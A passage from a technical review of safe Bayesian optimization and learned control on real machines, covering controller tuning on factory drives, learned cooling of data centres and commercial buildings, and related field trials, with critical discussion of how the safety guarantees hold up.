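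The standard version of MCLoSBO performed about as well as SafeOpt-MC. With two or three parameters, the version that chose settings during the current lap did better. MCLoSBO allows engineers to refit the length-scales during the run without affecting safety, but doing so made the results more variable and, in the standard version, worse. An engineer might still choose MCLoSBO because its assumptions are easier to question, but the simulations don't show that it would prevent accidents that SafeOpt-MC would cause.

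### False measurements

During the drives, flaws in the communication protocol caused the optimizer to receive some false readings. The researchers recovered the correct values from the car's logs after the experiment. They consider the incident typical of real testing and say the method proved robust to it.

The proof offers no such robustness. Its first step requires every reading to be within E of the truth, and a transmission fault can cause a larger error. Suppose the car strays 1.7 m, leaving a true margin of 0.3 m, but the optimizer receives a margin of 1.0 m. With E = 0.1 and L = 4, the optimizer would certify settings up to 0.05 away if it had the correct reading. With the false one, it certifies settings up to 0.225 away, where the assumed slope allows the car to be as much as 2.6 m off its path.

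Only readings that are too favourable create this danger, because a margin that looks too small just slows the search. In the LoSBO rule that Fiedler and colleagues published, the safe set never shrinks, so a later, correct reading does not remove the settings that a false one let in. LoSBO was meant to improve on SafeOpt, but it is more fragile in this respect. Practical versions of SafeOpt recompute the safe set from all the data after every trial, so later readings may correct the mistake.

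The Opel's clean record is therefore not evidence for the guarantee, because one of the guarantee's conditions did not hold. The car may have stayed within its limits because the slopes left enough margin to cover the errors, because the false readings overstated the danger, or because few of the permitted settings near those it tried were dangerous. The copilot was a weaker safeguard than it seems, since the live plots presumably showed the same false readings that the optimizer received.

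Comparing the transmitted values with the car's own log after each lap would have exposed the fault, if the software could read the log in time. The rule's two numbers, L and E, also allow a check without extra equipment. If they are right, two correct readings from settings a distance d apart can differ by at most L·d + 2E. With L = 4 and E = 0.1, readings taken 0.05 apart can differ by at most 0.4. If a neighbouring lap had given a margin of 0.35, the false reading of 1.0 would fail this test. But with L = 10 the limit is 0.7 and the false reading passes, so choosing a more cautious slope makes the fault harder to detect.

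## Precision drives in factories

A factory drive makes the same short move thousands of times a day and measures its position very finely, so false readings like the Opel's are a smaller worry. It is harder to decide which measurement shows that the drive is stable. Since 2020, researchers at ETH Zurich and inspire, a Zurich company that brings research into manufacturing, have worked on this problem with a grinding machine, a rotary drive and a positioning stage of a type used to make semiconductors. All their hardware tests were demonstrations.

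### Three controllers, one inside another

A positioning axis usually has a cascade controller. The outermost part compares the target position with the measured one and asks for a speed. The middle part compares that speed with the measured one and asks for a torque. The innermost part sends the motor the current that produces the torque. The first two steps are:

speed command = Kp × position error

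torque command = Kv × (speed error + accumulated speed error / Ti)

The Zurich researchers tuned Kp, Kv and sometimes Ti, but not the current controller. Feed-forward terms add the effort the planned move should need, so the other terms only have to correct the remaining error.

The gains have an upper limit because the torque acts after a short delay and the machine's parts flex. If Kv is too high, the corrections arrive so late that they push the axis the way it is already swinging, and it vibrates. If Kp is too high, the position controller commands changes in speed that the speed controller can't deliver in time, and the axis overshoots. The limit on each gain therefore depends on the other. König, Ozols and colleagues (2023) write in *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* that even one trial with excessive vibration is unacceptable while a high-precision system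 is operating.

### Measuring stability

Engineers call a controller stable if swings die out after a disturbance, but no sensor measures this directly. *Performance-Driven Cascade Controller Tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2020), an early paper from the group, avoided the problem by restricting the gains to a range in which the axis was stable. Later studies replaced the range with a stability proxy, a number computed from each trial's recording that has to stay below a limit.

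Most of these proxies use a Fourier transform, which splits a recording into its frequencies, so that a vibrating axis shows up as a tall peak. In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) also tried, in simulation, a proxy that imitates an engineer judging a response by eye. It measures whether successive peaks in the response are growing.

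| Machine | Stability proxy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grinding machine (simulation) | Largest position error after arrival | Vibration with a small amplitude |
| Rotary drive | Tallest torque peak in a fixed frequency window | Vibration outside the window |
| Positioning stage | Tallest peak in the speed error between 140 and 1,250 Hz, early in the settling phase | Slow swings, and vibration that grows later |
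| Linear drive (simulation) | Slope of successive peaks | Steady vibration that neither grows nor fades |

On the positioning stage, a filter fades out the recording about 150 milliseconds after the axis arrives. A vibration that starts at 1 nanometre and doubles every 100 milliseconds would still be below 3 nanometres when the fade begins, but would exceed a micrometre after a second. The slope test would detect this growth, but it would miss a vibration of constant strength, because the slope is then zero.

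A violently unstable axis would fail most of these tests. The gaps matter more near the limit, where SafeOpt and similar algorithms do much of their exploring. Someone also has to choose the limit, and on the positioning stage the researchers set it after a few preliminary experiments.

### The grinding machine

Khosravi, König and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, worked on an axis of about 390 kg that moves a grinding wheel. They first compared three optimizers in simulation, with 50 iterations per run:

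| Optimizer | Median violations per run |
|---|---|
| SafeOpt, model settings fitted to the first 15 trials | 5 |
| SafeOpt, constraint model fixed at more cautious settings | 0 |
| Constrained optimizer | 1 |

The cautious version had shorter length-scales and a larger prior variance. The constrained optimizer did well partly because the best gains were far from the limit, so finding them required little testing near it. SafeOpt, by contrast, tested gains near the limit to expand its safe set.

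Menn and colleagues cite studies for violations after refitting the length-scale. If the Zurich work is among them, that description needs correcting. The grinding-machine result comes from a simulation, and the researchers fitted the settings only once, after the initial trials. They never ran SafeOpt on the real machine. In the group's 2021 hardware study, on the rotary drive, they fixed the settings from the start. Refitting isn't always harmful. When König and colleagues refitted the settings at every iteration of a synthetic test in the 2023 paper, their two safe methods had violation rates of 0.03% and 0.07%.

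For the real grinding machine, Khosravi and colleagues chose the constrained optimizer and set its limits by experiment. They raised one gain at a time until the spectrum of the position error crossed a threshold, called the gain at that point the critical gain, and allowed the optimizer to use at most 75% of it. Finding these limits took 26 of the 46 experiments. Training the model took another 15, and the optimizer needed only five more. This search for the limits deliberately brought the machine to the edge of instability, under supervision and in small steps. It also ignored how the two gains affect each other, which is one reason to keep a wide margin.

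The scan was necessary. The best Kv was 5.9 in simulation, but on the machine the optimizer's first choice was 1.43, which was already at the edge of the permitted range. An engineer who trusted the simulation would have started with about four times that gain.

Even the measured limits applied only to an idle machine, because the tuning mode involves no grinding. Khosravi and colleagues warn that grinding forces could make gains at those limits unsafe. They therefore added to the score a penalty that grows as the gains approach their critical values, and tuned again. The new gains halved the overshoot and improved overall performance by more than 20% over the original settings.

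### A rotary drive under changing conditions

A machine that carries different loads needs different gains, and gains that are safe with one load may be unsafe with another. In *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization*, König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) gave the model the current condition as a context, so the safe set changes with it. Berkenkamp and colleagues had done the same with their drone's speed.

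Their algorithm is a version of GoOSE, which *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) introduced. SafeOpt expands its safe set in every direction that might be useful, whereas GoOSE starts with a setting suggested by an ordinary optimizer. If the model certifies that setting as safe, GoOSE runs it. If the setting is only possibly safe, GoOSE tests certified settings near it until the model certifies the suggested setting or rules it out. This avoids unnecessary trials in regions that nobody wants to use.

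The 2021 study used a rule of thumb for β, setting it to 3. Every SafeOpt-type implementation that Fiedler and colleagues knew of before their own also used a rule of thumb for β.

In the first hardware test, König and colleagues changed the feed-forward gain every 50 iterations and told the algorithm its value. The search did not converge in the first 50 iterations, at a feed-forward gain of 1.0. For the fifth and last value, 1.1, it needed only 16. The model's length-scale explains much of this. It was 0.3 for the feed-forward gain, so the correlation between results at 1.05 and 1.1 was

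exp(−(0.05/0.3)²/2) ≈ 0.99,

and even between 0.9 and 1.1 it was 0.80. By the last change, the algorithm had four closely related sets of results to draw on.

In the second test, the researchers wrapped elastic bands around the axis to increase friction. The algorithm used the average torque to estimate the change in friction and returned to nearly its former accuracy within ten iterations. Neither test violated a constraint.

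Load changes, the case that matters most in a factory, were tested only in simulation. The load's moment of inertia doubled and later returned to normal, again without violations in ten runs. The algorithm inferred the load from noise in the speed signal and treated readings within 0.15 of each other as the same condition. The two loads gave average readings of about 1.83 and 1.5, so the bands around them nearly overlapped. With a noisier sensor, the algorithm could have confused the two loads.

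The paper's appendix shows what happens when the algorithm doesn't know the context. With the doubled load, aggressive gains caused no dangerous vibration, so the algorithm added them to its safe set. When the load returned to normal, it kept using them and violated both the vibration limit and the limit on tracking error several times. Removing a load can thus be the dangerous moment. (The drone algorithm ETSO was designed for such unannounced changes.)

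König and colleagues repeated the feed-forward test on the real drive without giving the algorithm the context, and some trials violated a limit there too, mostly the one on tracking error. On the hardware, therefore, only the runs in which the algorithm received the context were free of violations. Those runs were also a mild test of safety, because the feed-forward gain strongly affects which gains are best but hardly affects which are stable.

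### Noise that depends on the setting

Some controller gains perform almost the same on every move, while others do well on one move and poorly on the next. A standard Gaussian process assumes equal noise everywhere, so it gives too much weight to measurements from the erratic gains, and its confidence intervals there are too narrow.

Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1 and the model assumes noise of 0.1. After one reading, the standard deviation at that setting is about 0.1, so with β = 3 the interval is the estimate ± 0.3. If the real noise is 0.5, the true value lies outside that interval more than half the time. With the correct noise, the interval would be ± 1.34 after one reading and ± 0.47 after averaging ten.

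The 2023 method by König and colleagues estimates the noise as it goes:

1. It repeats the move ten times at each setting and records the mean error and the variance.
2. A separate Gaussian process learns how the variance depends on the gains.
3. The performance model uses a pessimistic estimate of that variance, divided by ten because it works with averages.
4. The algorithm looks for a low value of error + α × variance, where α sets how strongly it avoids erratic settings.

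However, the method corrects only the performance model. The safety model still assumes constant noise, and the paper leaves fixing that to future work. If vibration readings are also noisier at some gains than at others, the safe set still has the flaw shown in the example above.

The researchers tested the method on a positioning stage made by Schneeberger, tuning three gains and the acceleration feed-forward. They ran it once with α = 0, which ignores the variance when choosing settings, and once with α = 100. The last column below is the score that the second run was trying to minimise:

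| Tuning | Average error | Variance | Error + 100 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, α = 0 | 2.46 nm | 0.0092 nm² | 3.38 |
| Learned, α = 100 | 2.54 nm | 0.0083 nm² | 3.38 |
| Built-in auto-tuner | 4.99 nm | 0.0058 nm² | 5.57 |

Both runs halved the auto-tuner's error without a violation. They tied on the risk-averse score, so avoiding erratic settings made no difference to the final result. The auto-tuner's gains were the steadiest of all. König and colleagues explain that the most accurate settings on this machine happened to be among the steady ones.

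They attribute the advantage over the auto-tuner to the noise model, but their hardware test didn't include a learner without a noise model. Zagorowska and colleagues tested such learners on a stage from the same manufacturer. GoOSE's error was 40% lower than the auto-tuner's, and a new version of SafeOpt had an error 56% lower. Part of the gain in both studies may come simply from the acceleration feed-forward, which the auto-tuner left at zero and the learners raised to between 0.7 and 1.

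The noise-aware method's greater accuracy took more time. It needed 32 seconds per iteration, or about 53 minutes for a run of 100, compared with two minutes for the auto-tuner. Ordinary SafeOpt was far slower because it works through a grid of candidate settings and, for each safe one, recalculates the model to see whether a trial there could enlarge the safe set. Zagorowska and colleagues stopped it after four hours and 50 iterations, when a single iteration was taking 20 minutes and its best error was still 2.6 times the auto-tuner's. Their version replaces the grid with a numerical search and finished 100 iterations in 37 minutes.

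### Tuning while the machine works

These methods still depend on well-chosen model settings. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, learned these settings from data instead of choosing them by hand. This sped up the search on a high-precision motion system while maintaining safety.

In *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (2024), König, Krishnadas and colleagues went on to tune a Schneeberger stage continuously as its payload and the length of its moves changed. They simplified GoOSE by choosing the model's starting assumptions so that, before any trial, every setting counts as unsafe but possibly perfect. The search for better performance then moves towards the edge of the safe set, so the algorithm no longer needs separate trials to expand it. When the payload alternated between 0.4 and 2 kg, the algorithm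 found the best gains almost at once after the third change.

The researchers compared this with a common industrial approach, which stores good gains for selected conditions in a table and interpolates between them. They recorded about 1,900 combinations for the table, including moves of 5 and 10 mm. For a 6 mm move, the interpolated gains made the stage unstable and triggered the automatic emergency stop, so interpolating between safe settings does not guarantee safe gains. Neither the learner nor the built-in auto-tuner violated the stability limit in this comparison.

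Hidden context is again a problem in continuous operation. To keep up with the machine, one version of the algorithm calculates gains several moves ahead, and König and colleagues warn that an unexpected change could make those gains unsafe. If a calculation isn't ready in time, the machine uses a preset safe controller. Once the algorithm has learned enough, it stops updating its model until it detects a new condition or a constraint violation, so a change it cannot detect restarts the updates only after causing a violation.

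The 2024 paper presents the method as suitable for industrial use, but its evidence comes from experiments on one stage, and it leaves safety-critical industrial robots to future work. For most drives, the built-in auto-tuner is a strong alternative because it takes two minutes and needs no model settings, and many jobs don't require the last few nanometres of precision.

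## Cooling plants in data centres and commercial buildings

A cooling plant has to keep servers or people cool while a learner adjusts it, so it can't stand still between tests as a factory drive can. Some changes also take hours to show their full effect, whereas a drive can repeat a test move every few seconds. Most learners tried on real plants choose new settings every few minutes from the latest sensor readings, which makes them closer to reinforcement learning than to SafeOpt.

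### Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a program that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. The operators said that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort, so the two companies built a version that controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes this version, which read thousands of sensors every five minutes and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. It then sent the data centre the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met its safety constraints.

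Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

1. The system estimated its own uncertainty and discarded actions in which it had low confidence.
2. It checked each action against a list of constraints from the operators, and the data centre's local control system then checked it again against its own.
3. Software watched continuously for constraint violations.
4. After a violation, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state.
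5. Handovers were gradual, to prevent sudden changes.
6. The cloud system and the plant stayed in constant communication.
7. The site's ordinary rules were ready as a backup.
8. Operators could override the system at any time.

The companies also kept the system within a narrow operating range, which gave up some of the possible savings.

At launch, the plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than in the past, and nine months later they used about 30% less. Because the comparison is with earlier records, changes in weather, load or equipment may explain part of the gain. Gamble and Gao don't report how often any of the eight safeguards had to act, so outsiders can't tell which ones mattered. They describe routine operation in several data centres, although it had lasted only months. The earlier advisory system is known for a 40% cut in cooling energy, but *Digital Twin-Based Cooling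 System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes criticism that this figure lacked peer review and reproducibility.

Sources also disagree about whether Google's data-centre cooling system used reinforcement learning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that it was more than predictive control. DeepMind researchers Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, list the data centres among the real applications of reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao never use the term, and a program that predicts a short way ahead and picks the best option could be called either reinforcement learning or predictive control. For safety, it matters more whether the system deliberately tried uncertain actions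 to learn from them. The 2018 account mentions no such exploration, but a later version of the algorithm did explore, in two occupied buildings.

### The trials with Trane

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports two field trials with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus. The other served a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

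A chiller cools the water that circulates through a building and passes the heat to a second water loop, which carries it to cooling towers outside. Hand-written rules normally decide which machines run and set a target for each, such as a water temperature, which the machine's own controller then maintains. The learning program, BCOOLER, set the targets instead and left the machines' own controllers unchanged. At one plant, it chose 12 values, including the water temperature of three chillers, the water flow, and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use.

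BCOOLER made a decision every five minutes:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which satisfied 59 constraints on the settings themselves.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, along with the worst value of each of 24 constrained sensor readings.
3. For every reading with an upper limit, the program added the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average. If the total exceeded the limit, it discarded the combination.
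4. In 95% of decisions, it chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In the other 5%, it turned the penalty into a bonus and picked at random, favouring combinations that looked cheap but uncertain.

The program retrained its networks each day with the latest data. About 14 of its 288 daily decisions were exploratory, and these also had to pass the filter in step 3.

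The filter has the same form as SafeOpt's test, with a multiplier of 1, but its standard deviation measures only how much the predictions of ten similar networks differ. The networks shared a design and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they received the data. All ten can make the same error, in which case the standard deviation is small even though the predictions are wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore claim only that BCOOLER respects the sensor limits if its predictions are correct.

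The program could check the 59 constraints on settings before acting, without relying on predictions. The 24 sensor constraints applied to future readings, which depended partly on the weather and on what people in the building did. No program could guarantee that those constraints would be met, and small violations were acceptable.

### Savings and violations

The researchers alternated daily between BCOOLER and the hand-written rules for about three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outside temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat takes the 9% figure to be the university's.

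Trane had improved the rules before the trials, so the savings compared with an average plant's rules might be larger. BCOOLER saved most in cool weather and at low load, when the machines had spare capacity and it had more options. It saved energy partly by running the cooling towers harder, which gave the chillers colder water and saved more energy than the towers used. The old rules had kept that water's target temperature fixed.

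The savings grew during the trials. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data may have improved the model, autumn weather may have left more room for savings, or software fixes may have helped. They could not test these explanations because comparing two versions of the program would have meant running them side by side for months. The savings percentages therefore reflect the team's ongoing repairs as well as the algorithm itself.

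Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER satisfied the sensor constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to the rule-based controller's. People had been living and working under the rule-based controller, so matching its record suggests that they were no worse off. But the managers wrote the list of constraints specially for BCOOLER, and some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. A program designed around the list did about as well as rules written without it. The comparison also averages over a whole trial, so it gives little information about how large the worst violation was or how long it lasted.

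### A model that ignored its own actions

Early versions of the model predicted energy use and temperatures well, but changing the proposed settings hardly changed the predictions. The usual measure of accuracy did not reveal this serious flaw.

The reason is that nearly all the training data came from the hand-written rules, which always respond to the same conditions in the same way. Suppose the rules always run one chiller at low load and two at high load. A model can then predict energy use accurately from the load alone and learn nothing about the effect of a second chiller. Its predictions fail only for combinations the rules never produced, such as two chillers at low load, and BCOOLER needed predictions for such combinations every five minutes.

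The flaw also disables the safety filter. If the predictions don't depend on the action, all 100,000 candidates get the same predicted temperature, so the filter either passes or rejects all of them.

The researchers found the problem by borrowing the idea of unit tests from software engineering. Each test took a recorded moment, changed one setting and compared the change in the model's prediction with the change an expert would expect. At a load of about 200 tons of cooling (roughly 700 kW), for example, the plant's records showed that two chillers used more energy than one, while at 800 tons they used less. A model that predicted no difference failed the test. The team collected a few dozen such relationships, generated many tests from them automatically and combined the results into one score:

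score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / typical size of the change

This score became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

The researchers repaired the model in two steps. They first cut its inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own sets of inputs, accepting that ordinary prediction error sometimes rose. The model still could not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, so they then trained it only on data from days when BCOOLER was in control. This meant discarding about ten times as much data from the rule-based controller. The smaller set was more useful because its actions were more varied, which is an argument for exploration even in an occupied building.

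In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) had the same problem of confusing correlation with cause when they built a simulator from hotel records. Cooling valves open when rooms are hot, so on some units the simulator associated an open valve with a hot room instead of with cooling. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell when the valve opened. The team eventually dropped the simulator.

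Unit tests cover only the relationships that someone thought to write down. The expected answers also came partly from the plant's records, which are least informative about the actions that the rules seldom varied.

### Constraints that nobody could list in advance

Luo and colleagues found that building managers had the same difficulty with safety limits. The managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they could not define every such situation mathematically in advance, which nobody had ever asked them to do. Some limits were also complicated. For example, the upper limit for one temperature depended on several other measurements and on values that the manager might change later.

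Constraints that are each sensible on their own can conflict. Suppose one rule requires a chilled-water target of 44°F or lower in humid weather, and another limits changes in the target to 1°F per decision. If the target is at 47°F when the air turns humid, no action satisfies both rules. A conflict like this can go unnoticed for weeks until the weather triggers it. In the trials, BCOOLER sometimes had no actions left after filtering, and the researchers had to work out with Trane which constraints were incompatible.

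They found other faults by comparing BCOOLER's actions with those taken under the old rules. Several times, BCOOLER would have chosen the same action as the rules if its constraints had allowed it, so Trane and the researchers relaxed those constraints.

Both methods detect only constraints that are too strict. The signs are an empty list of allowed actions, or a forbidden action that the old rules took without harm. If a constraint is missing, neither sign appears, and the program takes an action that nobody thought to forbid. It will tend to repeat that action if it saves energy. The drone that crashed while its position error was within bounds was also missing a constraint. In a building, the remaining protection is a person who notices that something looks wrong, or a separate limit in the local control system.

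### Drifting sensors and the 47°F setting

Cooling plants change while an algorithm is learning to control them. Dirt and mineral deposits make chillers less efficient over months or years, and cleaning restores their efficiency at once. During the trials, engineers also made several changes to the software that carried out BCOOLER's commands.

Temperature sensors drift too. When only one chiller is running, the sensor at its outlet and the sensor in the shared supply pipe should show nearly the same temperature. Luo and colleagues plotted the two readings against each other and found that they often differed, until a recalibration made them jump. Data recorded before such a jump can then appear to come from a different plant. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) also notes that learned cooling control has performed worse in the field as conditions changed.

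Other readings were missing, stuck or physically impossible. Some sensors used different units from the constants in the constraints, which is unsafe. If a limit of 45 means degrees Fahrenheit but the sensor reports Celsius, the program would accept water at 113°F.

Ali and colleagues protect their hotel forecaster, which learns from every reading, by limiting how far any one reading can change it. After three recorded spikes of 3 to 5°C, its forecasts settled again within 45 minutes. This works for sudden faults but probably not for a drifting sensor, because each reading looks plausible and the model gradually follows the drift.

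One of BCOOLER's responses to faulty sensors is described in the paper as an improvement it discovered. Warmer supply water saves energy, but the upper limit at the sensor in the shared pipe was 45°F (about 7°C). The sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher than the shared sensor, so BCOOLER learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the shared sensor to exactly 45°F.

Whether this was clever or dangerous depends on which sensor was wrong:

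| Fault | True water temperature | Shared sensor shows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2°F high | 45°F | 45°F | The water is within its limit, and the plant saves energy |
| Shared sensor reads 2°F low | 47°F | 45°F | The water is too warm, and no alarm sounds |
| None, because a technician has just corrected the chiller sensor | 47°F | 47°F | The water is too warm until BCOOLER adapts, but the violation is visible |

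Luo and colleagues treat the case as the first of these. The first two are indistinguishable from BCOOLER's data, because in both the chiller shows 47°F and the shared sensor 45°F. Retraining cannot help, since more data would only show the same 2°F difference. To tell them apart, someone has to measure the water with a third, trusted thermometer. Comparing several chillers would also help, because if all of them read 2°F above the shared sensor, the shared sensor is more likely to be wrong.

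An error in the shared sensor matters more than an error in most others because the constraint is defined by that sensor's reading. If the sensor reads low, a program that saves energy by running the water as warm as permitted will let the water get warmer than the limit. Capping the chiller's setting at 45°F would have prevented the dangerous case, but it would have wasted energy in the harmless one.

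### The switch and the hand-written chiller rule

The old rules controlled both plants by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the building management system ignored them until an operator turned on a switch. The building management system also ran its own safety checks on each action and could change the action before passing it to the equipment.

Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if it produced no action because of a bug or a conflict between constraints. Trane and the researchers could also disable it whenever they disliked its recommendations. If they did, someone at Trane had to turn it back on by hand, which gave people a chance to find the cause first. People discovered some of the faulty sensor data only because the system had removed BCOOLER from control.

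Luo and colleagues don't say how often that happened, so the safety record is incomplete. If BCOOLER tended to lose control in difficult conditions, the hours left in the comparison were the easier ones.

The researchers wrote a separate rule for how many chillers to run, based on engineering knowledge and past data, and left the remaining settings to BCOOLER's learned model. To protect the machines, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Turning one off therefore required the others to carry the load for the next two hours, or 24 decisions, but BCOOLER's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The researchers also kept the order in which the chillers take turns out of the learned model, because the effects of that order last for weeks.

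The 9% and 13% savings therefore came from learning and new hand-written rules together, and the trials cannot show how much each contributed. Such combinations seem to be normal. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) finds that learned controllers rarely replace the conventional layer completely, and that a layer that enforces constraints usually remains beneath them.

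### Tuning a radiator in simulation

Researchers have also applied methods related to SafeOpt to building control, on a smaller scale. In *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning*, Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues (2019) tuned the two gains of a controller that opens and closes a radiator valve. They tested the method only in simulation, using a Siemens model of a 25 m² room and recorded weather from Zug, Switzerland, between October 2016 and March 2017.

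Each trial lasted one day, so a heating season allowed about 145 trials. The constraints limited how long the room took to warm up, how far its temperature overshot the target and how much the valve moved. The researchers set these limits so that 97.5% of past operation would have counted as safe.

SafeOpt's exploration method was too slow for this. A few dozen trials to expand the safe set take little time on a drone, but here they would have taken weeks of winter, and performance was still poor at the end of the season. Fiducioso and colleagues therefore kept the safe set and just tried the most promising setting inside it. Sui and colleagues had warned that such a rule can get stuck, but it didn't in this room, and the safe set still grew.

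The method lowered the total penalty score by 32% compared with the fixed controller gains Siemens used at the time. The score gives equal weight to warm-up time, overshoot, valve movement and heating effort, so the heating bill did not necessarily fall by the same percentage. Ordinary Bayesian optimization with the same weather information lowered the score by 28%, after performing very poorly on some days early in the season. It eventually found the same gains, and the safety constraints helped mainly by ruling out those early experiments.

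The model had to include the outside temperature as a context, just as Berkenkamp and colleagues' model included their drone's speed. Without it, an algorithm that had learned only on days at +5°C would calculate the same uncertainty for the same gains at −5°C, where they might be unsafe.

The best gains changed considerably at about −3°C because the heating system adjusts its water temperature to the weather. The model used a squared-exponential kernel for outside temperature, which assumes smooth changes, so it was most likely to be overconfident near this abrupt shift. A real building may have other abrupt shifts that the simulator lacks.

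### A budget for small violations

The managers in the Trane trials accepted small violations but could not say what penalty each should carry. *VABO* (Xu, Jones and colleagues, 2021) formalizes such tolerance through violation-aware Bayesian optimization, which gives the optimizer a fixed budget for violations.

The optimizer was tested on a detailed computer model of a prototype vapour compression system, the type of machine inside an air conditioner or a chiller. It adjusted an expansion valve and two fan speeds to reduce power use. The refrigerant leaving the compressor had to stay at or below 331 K (58°C) because higher temperatures break down the oil and wear out the machine, but a short, small excess does little harm.

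The cost of a violation is the square of the excess in kelvins. A budget of 10 therefore pays for ten violations of 1 K or forty of 0.5 K, but for only one of about 3.2 K. Before each trial, the optimizer keeps only the settings that are very likely to cost no more than the permitted share of the remaining budget. When that share is the whole remaining budget B, as in the reported tests, the condition is

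μ + zσ ≤ 331 + √B

where μ and σ are the predicted temperature and its standard deviation, and z depends on how much risk the user accepts. It then chooses among the remaining settings by the same rule as the crash-tolerant method for the jumping robot Solo, with the original temperature limit in place of the crash threshold.

The budget thus moves SafeOpt's boundary outwards, and the boundary moves back in as the optimizer uses the budget up. With the full 10 available, the effective limit is 334.2 K. After a 2 K violation, which uses 4 of the 10, the limit drops to 333.4 K. A 5% chance of exceeding the budget at any point in 20 trials allows a risk of about 0.26% per trial, which corresponds to a z of 2.8. As with SafeOpt, this guarantee holds only if the statistical model is right.

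In simulation, the method cut power use by about 9% in 20 steps compared with the best of the initial safe settings. It improved much faster than a SafeOpt-type method and stayed within its budget for constraint violations. An ordinary constrained optimizer improved almost as fast, but its violations added up to more than ten times the budget, mostly because it made large changes to the valve while the indoor fan was running slowly.

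Xu and colleagues also ran their method with a violation budget of zero, and it still found better settings sooner than the SafeOpt-type method. Being allowed to break the limit therefore explains only part of the advantage. The rest probably comes from not running trials just to expand the safe set, a change that also helped with the simulated radiator.

A budget suits damage that builds up gradually, such as wear. It would be a poor choice for a pipe that bursts at a certain pressure, since a single violation might burst it. The simulated test also counted only the temperature after the machine had settled, so a brief peak before that used none of the budget. Someone still has to choose the size of the budget and the formula for how much of it each violation uses, which may be no easier than answering the questions the building managers struggled with.

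### Trials in 2025 and 2026

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes the best recent field trial, in which each method adjusted a heat pump's thermostat for one month in an occupied house in Indiana. Model predictive control plans ahead using a model of the building that engineers have prepared. The reinforcement learner started from historical data and kept adapting, without training in a simulator. All the earlier peer-reviewed field tests of reinforcement learning in homes that the researchers could find totalled 43 days.

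| | Reinforcement learning | Predictive control |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3%) | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%) |
| Reports of discomfort | 3 | Comfort stayed acceptable |
| Estimated work for another house | About 6 days | About 9 days |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, measured against a constant thermostat setting.)

The intervals overlap almost completely, so the trial does not show that reinforcement learning saves more. Reinforcement learning also kept the house cooler, which probably accounts for some of its savings. One of the complaints came while the controller was still adapting, and the other two came halfway through the month. Mulayim and colleagues name two unsolved problems: giving the learner a safe starting point, and mismatches between the actions in its model and what the heat pump does.

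In data centres, learned control has spread slowly. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning from recorded data saved 14 to 21% in a working data centre. Yet *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) still describes reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as in its early stages. Chervonyi and colleagues give some of the reasons. A learner in a live plant can explore only cautiously and gets a new reading every few minutes at best, and the owners must agree to how much it may experiment. They built a simulator partly to avoid these limits.

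Ali and colleagues have been more cautious and have not yet let their learned controller operate a hotel's cooling valves. Since 19 September 2026, it has run in "shadow mode" on 104 units, calculating a valve position every five minutes while the conventional controller operates the valves. If it takes over, fixed rules will let it move a valve by at most 10 percentage points per cycle, so fully opening a closed valve will take 50 minutes. This limit will prevent sudden swings but also slow the response to a room that is already too hot.

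Running the controller in shadow mode has exposed several faults without causing any guest discomfort. On the smallest type of unit, which the controller had not been trained on, its commands jumped between extremes. The fan on those units was off in 23% of cycles, although the hotel's earlier records showed it always running. An energy meter was also broken, so nobody could calculate savings yet.

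The planned conditions for leaving shadow mode look loose. A unit can qualify after five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, though a separate register must also mark it as live before any command reaches a valve. It loses control automatically only when the measured rate reaches 60%. Violations are probably mild, since the team's simulations of normal operation broke the comfort limits 57% of the time. Even so, these thresholds would let a controller leave guests uncomfortable more than a third of the time. The shadow run can't show whether this would happen, because the rooms are still responding to the old controller.

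## Chemical and gas plants

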